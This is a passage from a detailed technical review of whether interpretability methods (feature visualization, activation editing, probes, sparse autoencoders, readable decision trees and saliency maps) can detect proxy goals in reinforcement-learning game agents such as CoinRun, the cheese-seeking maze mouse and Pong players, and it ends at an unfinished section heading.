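Hilton's team found interpretable features only when they trained on many different levels. They proposed a "diversity hypothesis": features at a given level of abstraction tend to be interpretable if and only if the training distribution is diverse enough at that level. They reasoned that a network trained on too little variety can do well by memorizing, without learning features that generalize. An agent trained on 100 levels seemed to have memorized how long each level lasted, and its features focused on irrelevant background objects.

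To test the idea, the team varied the number of training levels, using seven different values and training two agents at each. Two researchers independently judged how interpretable each agent's eight features were, without knowing how many levels it had been trained on. They looked at whether a feature consistently responded to the same objects and whether its contributions to the critic's estimate made sense.

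| Training levels | New levels completed (two agents) | Features judged interpretable (lowest to highest of four ratings) | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 62%, 64% | 3.75% to 52.5% | 20% |
| 300 | 67%, 68% | 6.25% to 22.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 75%, 73% | 10% to 21.25% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90%, 90% | 23.75% to 45% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 98%, 97% | 53.75% to 90% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99%, 99% | 75% to 90% | 85% |
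| 100,000 | 99%, 99% | 70% to 96.25% | 84% |

The trend is clear, but the individual ratings are not very reliable. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher judged 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. The researchers could also partly guess the number of levels from how smoothly the critic's estimate rose, and they stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. The team called the results illustrative and the hypothesis "highly unproven".

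If the hypothesis is right, inspection would be least informative about the distinction that matters for detecting the proxy, which is between the coin and the end of the level. This is an inference that the team did not test. In CoinRun, the layout of obstacles changed from level to level, and the coin appeared at different places on the screen as the agent approached it, so the network had reason to learn a recognizable coin detector. But the coin was always at the end of the level, so the network had no reason to represent the two separately when deciding where to go.

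The team's observations about other layers fit this. They found readable features mainly in the layer that located objects, which is what random generation varied. The higher layers seemed to contain combinations of objects that were hard to decipher, which the team linked to the game always following the same few high-level rules. "Run right until the level ends" resembles one of those rules more than it resembles an object.

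The ratings are also limited as a way to detect reliance on proxies. Features received high ratings if their contributions made sense to a person who knew the game, as when a coin counted as a good sign. An agent could therefore score highly on interpretability even if its policy ignored the feature that looked most reassuring.

*Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained five new CoinRun agents with different algorithms and compared them using other tools: two kinds of heatmap and reconstructions of the agents' internal representations. Each agent trained for 1 million steps on only 10 levels, whereas the 2020 comparison used at least 100. If the diversity hypothesis is right, agents trained on so few levels should have few interpretable features, so their heatmaps are a poor guide to whether inspection would have caught the proxy in the published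 model.

*200 COP in MI*, a list of open problems in reverse-engineering neural networks, proposes building on the 2020 techniques to predict that the CoinRun agent will misgeneralize. It suggests starting with two nearly identical inputs on which a network acts differently, then tracing the difference through its layers. For this agent, a suitable pair might be the same scene with the coin in two different places. If the policy's output barely changes, the coin's position has little effect on the policy in that scene, which the critic's map did not reveal.

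## Reading a policy's internal features and rules

Alexander Turner, Ulisse Mini, Peli Grietzer and their collaborators studied another of Langosco and colleagues' agents, the mouse that looks for cheese. They compared the network's internal activity on nearly identical scenes with and without the cheese. Instead of analyzing an ordinary network, other researchers train a policy that a person can read from the start, such as a set of if-then rules. Both approaches have taught researchers about faulty agents, but the clearest case of finding a proxy before anyone tested for it comes from a readable policy.

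### The maze agent and its forecasters

Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of the maze agent. In version n, the cheese appeared at random in the top-right n by n squares of the maze. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of version 5, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues chose this version because they already knew that it misgeneralized. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

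Before the team published its results, Turner, posting as TurnTrout, invited readers to forecast them in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. The questions covered how the mouse would behave with the cheese outside its usual region, how many activations (the network's internal numbers) one would have to edit to redirect the mouse, and whether the network would turn out to have a single goal, several goals that depend on context, or "something else weirder". Turner promised to publish the results whether or not they were impressive.

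The forecasts varied widely. One reader, who had already heard a little about the results, gave a 25% chance that the team could easily redirect the mouse to a range of places by editing at most a tenth of the activations. Another gave 90% on a slightly looser version of the question.

Collecting forecasts is a good guard against hindsight bias, since findings about a network can look obvious once explained. But readers knew from the start of the questionnaire that the agent misgeneralized, so it did not test whether anyone could have detected this from the network's internals.

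### When the mouse goes for the cheese

The team first studied the agent's behaviour by running it in 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 runs in which the cheese was outside the top-right 5 by 5 region and the path to the cheese split from the path to the corner at a "decision square". The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these runs, so it relied on the corner only partly.

They then tried to predict the mouse's choice with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum s into a probability:

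P(reaches cheese) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

Three distances each lowered s: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two. The prediction was right 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". Removing the distance from the cheese to the top-right square lowered accuracy the most, to 75.9%. Removing either of the others lowered it by less than a percentage point.

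An agent that maximized discounted reward would respond to the number of steps to the cheese, not its straight-line distance. The mouse's choices appeared to depend on both. Mini and colleagues conclude that it has several goals, and that the situation determines which one it pursues. They repeated the regression on versions 3 to 15, with about 550 mazes each. Of the 39 weights, 35 were negative, three were zero and one was positive, so the pattern probably isn't specific to one network. Versions 1 and 2 never went for cheese outside the top-right region.

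The team misread the mouse's behaviour at first, even though they already knew about the failure. In their online write-up, also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, they admit they expected a cheese goal and a corner goal, and so dismissed runs that fitted neither as exceptions. In some mazes, the mouse stops at neither the cheese nor the corner. They still think it has some kind of top-right goal, but no longer believe the two goals together describe its behaviour.

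### Finding a channel and testing it

To look for the cheese goal inside the network, the team picked a layer about halfway through. It has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid that roughly corresponds to positions in the maze, for a total of 32,768 activations. They ran the network on two images of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first to get what they called the "cheese vector". If a layer had only two activations, with values (1, 3) with the cheese and (0, 2) without it, the cheese vector would be (1, 1). Since only the cheese changed between the images, the vector shows which activations respond to it.

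Grietzer then looked through the channels that the cheese affected. In channel 55, the activations were positive at the cheese's location and negative elsewhere, and the positive patch moved when he moved the cheese. Inspecting the channels by eye, the team found 11 out of 128 that tracked the cheese this way.

This shows that the network represents where the cheese is, but the policy might not use that information, so the team edited the activations to see whether the mouse's behaviour changed. Setting all of channel 55 to zero made the mouse slightly but reliably less inclined to seek the cheese, with no other visible effect. Subtracting the whole cheese vector at every step had a much larger effect. Across 100 mazes, the mouse was much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square and usually headed for the top right instead. Adding random numbers of similar size made the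 policy somewhat incoherent, so the effect of subtracting the cheese vector was not just general damage.

The most striking edit gave the network a false location. The team set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid position matching some empty part of the maze, and left the rest of the network alone. The mouse often went there. To measure this control, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and computed the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the path:

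score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₜ)^(1/t)

In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score per step was 0.647 when the team edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. A mouse that made each move correctly with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without straying only about 3% of the time, although it might stray and still arrive. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the team did not find. Hilton's buzzsaw edit was incomplete in the same way.

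A fourth test checked whether the 11 channels carry only the cheese's location. If they do, replacing their activations with those from a different maze should make no difference as long as the cheese is in the same place. The team tried this in 200 mazes. The most likely action at the decision square changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was not. On 30 mazes, they also compared these channels with 11 others picked at random, using the average change in the probabilities of the mouse's actions:

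| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

As expected, the cheese's location mattered only when replacing the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing these channels had some effect even when the cheese was in the same place, and that effect was larger than the effect of replacing other channels. Turner found these results weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were entirely true. The team suggests that it may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on the mouse's actions. The channels probably carry mainly the cheese's location, along with some other information.

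### What the cheese channels say about the wrong goal

A commenter on the write-up asked why the team called channel 55 part of the mouse's "motivation" when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. Turner replied that any motivation must eventually reduce to simple computations like this one, and that changing where the agent thinks the cheese is counts as redirecting its cheese-seeking. That use of the word is reasonable, but the commenter's distinction still matters for detecting a proxy, because such a channel, like CoinRun's coin feature, would probably be present in a sound agent too.

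A detector would need to find the policy's representation of the corner, and the evidence for one is more limited. The team built a "top-right vector" by extending the maze's open path further into the corner and subtracting the original maze's activations from the modified maze's. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to go there. They identified specific channels for the intended goal but none for the proxy.

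The study is strong evidence that researchers can locate and manipulate what a policy uses, but it gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate. The team inspected only one network's internals and already knew that network was faulty. Langosco and colleagues' other versions would have been a natural comparison. For example, someone could have counted the cheese-tracking channels in each version without knowing which was which, then checked whether the count predicted how often the mouse went to the cheese.

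Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, also examined one of these maze networks, knowing that it misgeneralized. Channels in the first layer responded to walls, paths and corners. In a later layer, several responded near the mouse, but none singled out the cheese. Trim and Grayston suggest that the network may have learned to ignore the cheese, or that the layer's resolution was too low to show it. Not finding the cheese in one layer is weak evidence that the policy ignores it, because Mini and colleagues found 11 cheese-tracking channels midway through their network. Removing the cheese from a maze gave a clearer result, as the agent still moved up, towards its usual corner, with a probability of over 80%.

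Other follow-ups also started from the known failure. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* looked for the failure's source inside the network, and *Exploring shard like behavior* used probes and carefully placed cheese to test whether the cheese influences the mouse only within a certain area around it.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on other policies

A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read some fact from a layer's activations. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, applies probes to an agent trained on the Procgen game Heist. In this game the agent collects up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, to open the locks between it and a gem. The probes tried to read which object the agent was currently after and which direction it should move in:

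| Layer | Current target | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| Convolutional 2 | 96.6% | 42.7% |
| Convolutional 3 | 99.3% | 63.6% |
| Convolutional 4 | 97.6% | 51.7% |
| Fully connected 1 | 87.5% | 62.9% |
| Fully connected 2 | 76.8% | 67.3% |
| Fully connected 3 | 20.4% | 21.1% |

The middle layers seem to identify the target, and the later layers seem to turn it into a direction. In the first layer, the probe did no better than chance, yet five individual channels each detected the blue key with over 90% accuracy. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that a network lacks the information. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, which was also true of the evidence from the cheese channels before the edits.

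The thesis also describes an agent with a habit like that of the keys-and-chests agent. In a test maze without locks, where it could walk straight to the gem, this agent took the blue key first 93% of the time. The internal analysis explained this behaviour by showing that the network used the same channels for every object, at different strengths, rather than a separate channel for each. Adding 4.8 to every activation in the fourth convolutional layer made the agent go for the green key 94% of the time.

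Sparse autoencoders did little to separate these objects in the Heist agent. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that a policy represents far more quantities than a layer has coordinates, so each coordinate mixes parts of many quantities, and an autoencoder tries to give each quantity its own direction. The thesis's autoencoders, five on each of two layers, preserved almost all of the agent's performance, but their features responded to several objects at different strengths, as the original channels did. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) warns more generally that a policy's representations need not form clean, meaningful concepts.

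Some of the Heist edits also cast doubt on the claim that a successful edit reveals how the agent works. Most of the single-location edits that redirected the agent needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they may exploit connections that the agent never uses in ordinary play. The +5.5 edit by Mini and colleagues also calls for some caution, because they tuned its size by hand. Their resampling test is less open to this objection because every replacement value came from a real maze.

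*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tries to favour features that matter for behaviour. For a game-playing agent with activations h, the autoencoder produces a sparse code z and a reconstruction ĥ. A second output, ℓ̂, predicts the scores ℓ that the policy gives to its possible actions. Training minimizes

‖ĥ − h‖² + β‖z‖₁ + α‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, the second keeps most features off, and the third, with α at 0.1, rewards features that help predict the agent's actions. The third term is a sensible addition, but a feature can predict an action without causing it. In CoinRun's training levels, a coin feature would help predict "run right" even if the policy ignored coins.

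*Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) studies robot policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements. It trained an autoencoder with 2,048 features, at most 64 of them active at once, on 500 task attempts and looked for features associated with success or failure. A detector built this way needs examples of failure, but an agent that follows a proxy provides none as long as the proxy leads to the goal, as it does throughout training.

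An agent may also have no goal for these tools to find. *Searching for Goals* examined the internals of a small agent in an open-ended toy world and found goal-dependent reflexes that could be at least partly redirected, but no long-range reasoning towards a goal. None of these probes, autoencoders or edits revealed a wrong goal that nobody had already seen in an agent's behaviour.

### A decision tree that follows the wall

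A decision tree applies yes-or-no tests to the observation, with each result determining the next test, until it reaches an action. In *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, Marton (2026) trains such trees as policies with standard reinforcement learning. The critic is still an ordinary neural network, but the tree alone determines the agent's actions.

Marton's case study uses DistShift, a small grid world from the MiniGrid suite. The agent has to reach a goal square without stepping into lava, and neither the goal nor the lava moves during training. The trained tree solved the task reliably. Each of its rules checks whether a certain object is at a certain position in the 3 by 3 area the agent can see. Marton read these rules and found that the agent had learned to avoid stepping into lava and to keep an empty square on its left, which amounts to following the wall. It had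 not learned to look for the goal or find a way around the lava.

He then built test levels with the goal and lava in random places, and the agent got stuck, as expected from the rules. After retraining on randomized levels, the new tree solved them, and its rules now included recognizing the goal and walking into it.

By this account, inspection came first and the behavioural test confirmed it, whereas the maze study worked in the opposite order. Marton already had some reason to suspect the agent, because MiniGrid's designers built DistShift to test for misgeneralization and its goal never moves. Reading the tree revealed the specific rule the agent was using.

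The retrained tree is also the closest example in these studies of a sound agent that someone inspected. Marton read it and found sensible rules, but he knew how he had trained it. Even if he correctly judged the tree to be sound, one case is far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

### The Pong player that watches its opponent

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found a proxy they had not been looking for. Their agents make decisions in stages that people can inspect. The first stage lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position and size. The second computes relations between them, such as distance and speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then distill it into a decision tree by training the tree to imitate the network's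 choices.

In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The researchers traced one of their agent's decisions through the tree and found that the decision depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles. The agent appeared largely to ignore the ball. They then found that the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball's height with a small delay, and the correlation between the two heights is above 99%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may be the more reliable cue.

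To check this reading, they made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. Their agent's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks they had trained on the game's images. They also tested a version in which the opponent stops moving after it returns the ball. This usefully complements the first test, in which an agent might fail simply because the screen looks unfamiliar without a visible opponent.

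Delfosse and colleagues describe the problem as previously unknown, even though Pong is one of the oldest and most studied games in the field. The discovery is therefore much better evidence for inspection than a case where the researchers knew what to look for. But it is only one case, and researchers who read a policy and found nothing might have been less likely to report it.

The study examined nine games with three training runs for each type of agent, but it was not designed to measure error rates. In Skiing, for example, the researchers traced a decision to the player's distance from a flag and concluded that the agent chose the correct action for the right reasons. They did not test this on an altered version of the game, so it can't be counted as a correct clearance. In Kangaroo, they noticed that agents punched monkeys instead of climbing to rescue a baby kangaroo. Punching earned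 more reward, so the fault was in the reward.

They fixed the Pong agent by removing the opponent from its list of objects, after which it could play both the normal game and the one with the invisible opponent. The repaired agent cannot follow the opponent's paddle, but an inspector would see that immediately because the paddle is missing from its inputs. A fair test for false alarms would need an agent that could see the opponent but had learned to follow the ball.

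### When the readable policy is not the deployed one

A developer who wants to deploy a neural network may be tempted to distill it into a tree and read that. Marton's results show why this is risky. He compared trees trained directly, small trees distilled from a neural network, and neural networks. The table gives average rewards over 25 evaluations, where higher is better:

| Task | Tree trained directly | Small distilled tree | Neural network |
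|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500 | 446 | 500 |
| Acrobot | −80 | −97 | −72 |
| Pendulum | −323 | −1,251 | −191 |
| LavaGap (larger version) | 0.953 | 0.458 | 0.760 |
| DistShift | 0.939 | 0.952 | 0.951 |

On Pendulum, the distilled tree did so much worse than the network that it was clearly a different policy. Its rules could include a proxy that the network does not use, or omit one that it does. A larger tree can imitate the network more closely but is harder to read. Marton's larger distilled trees averaged 292 nodes on the control tasks, compared with about 50 for the trees he trained directly. Even if the tree and the network earn similar rewards, they may rely on different features. On DistShift, the distilled tree scored almost exactly as well as the network, but a policy that follows the wall and one that seeks the goal could both score well there.

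Deploying the readable policy itself removes this problem, though the effect on performance appears from the table to depend on the task. The directly trained tree was clearly worse than the network on Pendulum, which involves continuous physical movement, but better on the larger LavaGap, a grid world. Delfosse and colleagues' agents matched or beat deep networks on all nine games. This comparison somewhat favors their agents, because the researchers removed concepts they considered unimportant and, in some games, added rewards for intermediate progress. In Skiing, the agents reached human scores with this help but did worse than random without it.

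The agents also depended on a list of objects taken from the game's memory. Simulated detection errors did little harm in most games, so an imperfect detector might be good enough. A more basic limitation is that a person has to choose the objects and relations on the list. Delfosse and colleagues note that their list omits maze layout, which an agent needs in Ms. Pac-Man. In Pong, the list happened to include the opponent's paddle. Without it, the readable agent would have had to follow the ball, and its rules would not have shown that the deep networks relied on the opponent's paddle.

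## Saliency maps of game-playing agents

Most agents that play from images have no readable rules, so researchers usually make saliency maps to learn what such an agent responds to. Making a map requires no retraining. Because the map covers the whole screen, it could in principle expose a proxy that nobody suspected.

### Ways to compute a map

The simplest map uses a gradient. Let f be an output of the network, such as the score the policy gives to its chosen action, and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The pixel's saliency is

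Sᵢ = |∂f/∂xᵢ|

which measures how quickly the output changes as the pixel gets slightly brighter or darker. Koch and colleagues used this kind of map on the CoinRun critic. Gradient maps are cheap but often hard to interpret. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, suggest that this is because the pixel changes with the largest effect on a network often make no physical sense.

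Their alternative is to blur a small patch of the screen and measure how much the policy's output changes. Let I be the current frame, A a blurred copy of it, and M a mask that is close to 1 at position (i, j) and fades towards 0 around it. The altered frame is

I′ = I × (1 − M) + A × M

with the multiplication done pixel by pixel. If u(I) is the list of scores the policy gives to its actions before converting them to probabilities, the saliency of the position is

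S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(I′)‖²

Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 0, and blurring the ball makes them all 1. The ball's saliency is ½(1 + 0 + 1) = 1. If blurring a cloud raises every score by 1, the cloud's saliency is 1.5. But adding the same amount to every score leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so the cloud would look more important than the ball even though blurring it doesn't affect behaviour. Greydanus and colleagues used scores rather than probabilities because scores produced sharper maps.

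*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) introduced object masking, which finds whole objects on the screen, covers each with the background colour and measures the change in the agent's estimated rewards. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the units of each earlier layer until it reaches the pixels. In a common version, a unit j with activity aⱼ and weights wⱼₖ to the units above it receives

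Rⱼ = Σₖ Rₖ × (aⱼwⱼₖ)⁺ / Σᵢ(aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺

where ⁺ means that negative values count as zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory, give each part of the image its average effect on the output over every order in which one could add the parts.

These methods can give different results for the same network. In the earlier example, either a coin or an end wall was enough to keep the critic's estimate at 1. Shapley values would split the credit equally between the two objects, as integrated gradients did, but masking would give each object zero. This redundancy is likely in training levels, where the proxy and the goal appear together.

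### Agents with planted hints

Greydanus and colleagues tested whether their maps could reveal a cue they had planted. In three Atari games, they added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen. These pixels encoded a strong expert agent's most likely action for some agents and had random values for control agents. Both kinds of agent learned to imitate the expert, and after 3 million frames all scored at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference in all three games.

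The design is sound because the control agents show what a map looks like when the hint is present but useless. However, the sample is very small for measuring error rates. If each game counts as one faulty agent and one sound one, all judged correctly, the 95% bounds are a hit rate of at least 37% and a false-alarm rate of at most 63%. The researchers also knew which agents had useful hints and where on the screen to look.

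They then showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one with useful hints and one control. The students first watched the videos without maps, then with them, and each time answered which agent had the more robust strategy:

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Agent with useful hints | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

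The number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18. Some of this gain may have come from participants watching the agents a second time, or guessing that the researchers expected the maps to change their minds.

The students also said what information each agent mainly used. When shown the maps, 67.7% named the hint pixels for the agent that relied on them. This is the share of viewers who were right about one agent, so it does not measure the share of agents that the method catches. Greydanus and colleagues do not report the corresponding figure for false alarms, which would be the share who named the hint pixels for the control agent.

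Hint pixels are also unusually easy to find because they stay in one place, away from the game's objects, and give the agent the right answer in every frame. A proxy like "go right" has no pixels of its own for a saliency map to highlight.

The maps were also useful for ordinary agents. Several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents appeared to track the maze's corridors but not the ghosts. This led the researchers to examine the reward, and they noticed that it did not penalize the agent for being caught by a ghost. But the agents were already playing badly, so the maps helped explain a failure that was already apparent.

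### The timer in Sonic

Maps have also highlighted cues that researchers had not planted. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on 47 levels of Sonic the Hedgehog, rewarding them for moving forward. Maps made with the blurring method highlighted the scoreboard and timer in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. The timer goes up as the agent progresses, and the background moves backwards as the character moves forward, so both are correlated with reward. Song and colleagues call reliance on such irrelevant features of the observation "observational overfitting".

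They then trained an agent that could see only the scoreboard, and it still reached the training target of 5,000 points. They also trained agents with the scoreboard blacked out and tested them on 11 new levels. Average reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one type of network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was 40.

These results make it plausible that the map identified a real problem, since the scoreboard alone is enough to do well in training and agents generalize better without it. However, both experiments trained new agents. A more direct test of the original agent would be to change its timer and see whether it plays differently.

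### How researchers have used maps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found that most claims based on saliency maps have no experimental follow-up. They collected 46 claims about agents' behaviour from 11 papers in a set of 90. All 46 treated the highlighted regions as what the agent was focusing on, and 40 also proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only 3 of the 46 came with additional experimental evidence.

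Two of these three claims came from researchers who altered the game. They suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they added a pellet next to the agent, which went past without eating it. They also inverted the triangular formation of ships in Space Invaders, and their agent kept shooting from the left and failed to clear them. In the third case, researchers suspected that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest had not learned to surface when its oxygen ran low. They ran it several more times and found that suffocation was its main cause of death.

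All three checks supported the researchers' suspicions, but this is weak evidence that claims based on saliency maps are usually right. The researchers chose which claims to test, and they might not have published a failed check.

Many of the other claims are hard to test at all. One, for example, was that a Seaquest agent had misunderstood a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show this to be false. Atrey and colleagues recommend putting claims in a standard form:

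{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

A popular claim about Breakout is that agents learn to aim the ball at a "tunnel", a gap in the wall of bricks that lets the ball reach the top. The standard argument is that bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly complete tunnel and therefore moves the paddle to hit the ball there. If this is right, moving the tunnel should move the saliency with it.

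To test such predictions, one has to change the right thing. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three classes of intervention:

| Class | Changes the pixels | Changes the game state | Changes the concept being tested | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise that people can't see |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
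| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

Most saliency maps are made by distorting the image the agent sees. If an intervention changes too much at once, called a fat-hand intervention, nobody can interpret the result. A fair test of a claim about objects needs a semantics-preserving intervention, which results in an image the game could produce. Atrey and colleagues made all their test images this way using Toybox, a version of several Atari games that lets researchers set the game state directly. They trained agents on Breakout and on Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, and made saliency maps for each agent using gradients, blurring and object masking.

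### Moving the tunnel, the score and the enemies

In Breakout, they shifted the bricks sideways to move the tunnel. The saliency on the tunnel became weaker when it moved left and stronger when it moved right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle left along with the tunnel, but the original pattern still did not reappear. The saliency therefore depended on the tunnel's position, not just its presence.

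This undermines the map as evidence that the agent aims at tunnels, but it doesn't show that the agent never does. Atrey and colleagues measured saliency in the altered scenes, not where the agent sent the ball. The strength of a network's response to an object can vary with the object's position without changing the action the network chooses.

In Amidar, the on-screen score was often as salient as the player's character. One hypothesis was that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed only the displayed number, in four ways: resetting it to zero from time to time, replacing it with random numbers, holding it fixed, or starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They ran 50 samples of each for 1,000 steps.

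The agent earned less reward with every change, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss varied. Yet the saliency of the score stayed close to its original pattern. For the object-masking maps, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward was between 0.04 and 0.27, so these maps couldn't show which changes would reduce reward the most.

However, this is a partial success for detecting proxies. The agent relied on the displayed score, since its behaviour changed when the display did, even though the display did not affect the game. A developer who noticed the score highlighted on the saliency map and tested it would have found a real fault.

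The third hypothesis, which the researchers formed from watching the maps, was that enemies become more salient as they approach the player. This would suggest that the agent had learned to watch for nearby threats. With the object-masking maps, the researchers found no consistent relationship between distance and saliency over 1,000 frames, and moving the enemies closer or farther away had almost no effect.

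In the blurring maps, all five enemies were somewhat more salient when they were closer during ordinary play, with correlations between distance and saliency from −0.19 to −0.32. When the researchers moved the enemies, the correlations ranged from −0.13 to 0.13. Something else that varied with distance probably caused most of the pattern in ordinary play. A developer who only watched more episodes would have become more confident that distance was the cause.

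### Pixels and objects

These failures have a common source. In a game, the underlying state determines the pixels, the network turns the pixels into action scores, and many actions in a row make up the agent's behaviour. Computing a saliency map changes the pixels directly, which can produce an image the game would never draw, such as one with a half-blurred ball or a missing enemy. Training did not determine how the network should respond to such an image, so some of the saliency may reflect the network's reaction to the edit.

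Even when a policy's output changes because of what the blur removed, the change can have several explanations. Blurring a tunnel in Breakout also blurs the edges of the bricks around it, so the change doesn't show whether the agent was using the tunnel, the bricks or that part of the screen. People tend to choose the explanation that fits how they would play.

The blurring method also changes only the current frame. Greydanus and colleagues found that their Pong agent's map was nearly blank around the ball as it approached, and concluded that the agent was exploiting a predictable opponent with a precise series of moves. But this agent had a memory, so it could have used the ball's position in earlier frames. A blank region in the map is therefore weak evidence that an agent does not use the information in that region. Delfosse and colleagues had stronger evidence for their suspicion about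 their own Pong agents because they hid the opponent's paddle and measured the score.

Saliency maps can show sensitivity accurately without answering the developer's question. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) applied saliency maps to networks that predict reward rather than choose actions. The maps predicted how sensitive these networks were to changes in the environment, but not whether a policy optimal for the predicted reward would still be optimal for the true reward after the change.

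### What people learn from maps

Saliency maps with these limitations could still help people judge agents. *Local and global explanations of agent behavior* (Huber, Weitz and colleagues, 2021) tested this with 133 participants and three Pac-Man agents trained on different rewards. One agent received the game's normal reward, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. Participants watched short clips of each agent, described its strategy and picked the objects that mattered most to it. They then compared the agents in pairs and chose which one they would want to play for them.

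Huber and colleagues showed some participants clips from randomly chosen moments of agents' play. Others saw important moments, when the agent estimated that its best action was much better than its second best. Half of each group also saw saliency maps made with relevance propagation. The maps made no statistically significant difference, though participants who saw important moments tended to describe the agents' strategies better with maps, and those who saw random moments tended to compare agents better with them. Showing important moments instead of random ones had a clearer benefit than adding maps. Most participants did not mention the maps when explaining their answers, and one wrote, "I do not believe that the green highlighting was useful or relevant".

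The maps themselves may have been part of the problem. Huber and colleagues tested them by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones, one layer at a time from the output down, which should change any map that reflects what the network learned. The maps depended on the learned weights, but not enough on those in the last layers, which turn visual features into estimates for each action. As a result, the maps did not properly distinguish between the agent's possible actions. A developer would need that distinction to tell apart two agents that see the same objects but act on different ones.

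Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran a test closer to proxy detection. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents, one to eat dots, one to eat energy pills and ghosts, one to survive, and one to lose a life quickly. They gave 100 participants an explanation of an agent's decision and asked which of the four goals it was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions for each type of explanation, and guessing would be right 25% of the time.

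| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent acting after a similar situation in training | 53.0% |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

Participants did no better than guessing when they used the maps. For all four goals, the most common answer was wrong. When the agent's goal was to lose a life, for example, 37 of 100 answers said it was to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suggest that people misread the maps in consistent ways because the features they think matter for a given goal differ from those the network uses. Participants were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about maps, but only 24% of those were correct.

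Although some participants found the survey confusing, the study is good evidence that an untrained person cannot identify an agent's goal from a single saliency map. It is weaker evidence about developers, most of whom would know more about saliency maps than the participants did and could also look at many maps and watch the agent play. The study's agents were also trained on different rewards, whereas a developer looking for a proxy has to distinguish agents that might have learned different goals from the same reward.

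Two earlier studies also found limited benefits. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, participants could match maps to the Pac-Man clips they came from, but they might have done so even if the maps only outlined the objects on the screen. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) compared people who saw maps, a breakdown of the agent's expected rewards, both or neither. Only eight participants pointed out a particular bug in the agent, and all eight had seen the reward breakdown. Maps may have helped participants notice that the agent acted differently when it expected to die, since 10 of the 15 who noticed this had seen maps. But half the conditions included maps, so about 7 or 8 would be expected by chance if the groups were equal in size.

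### Measuring saliency during training

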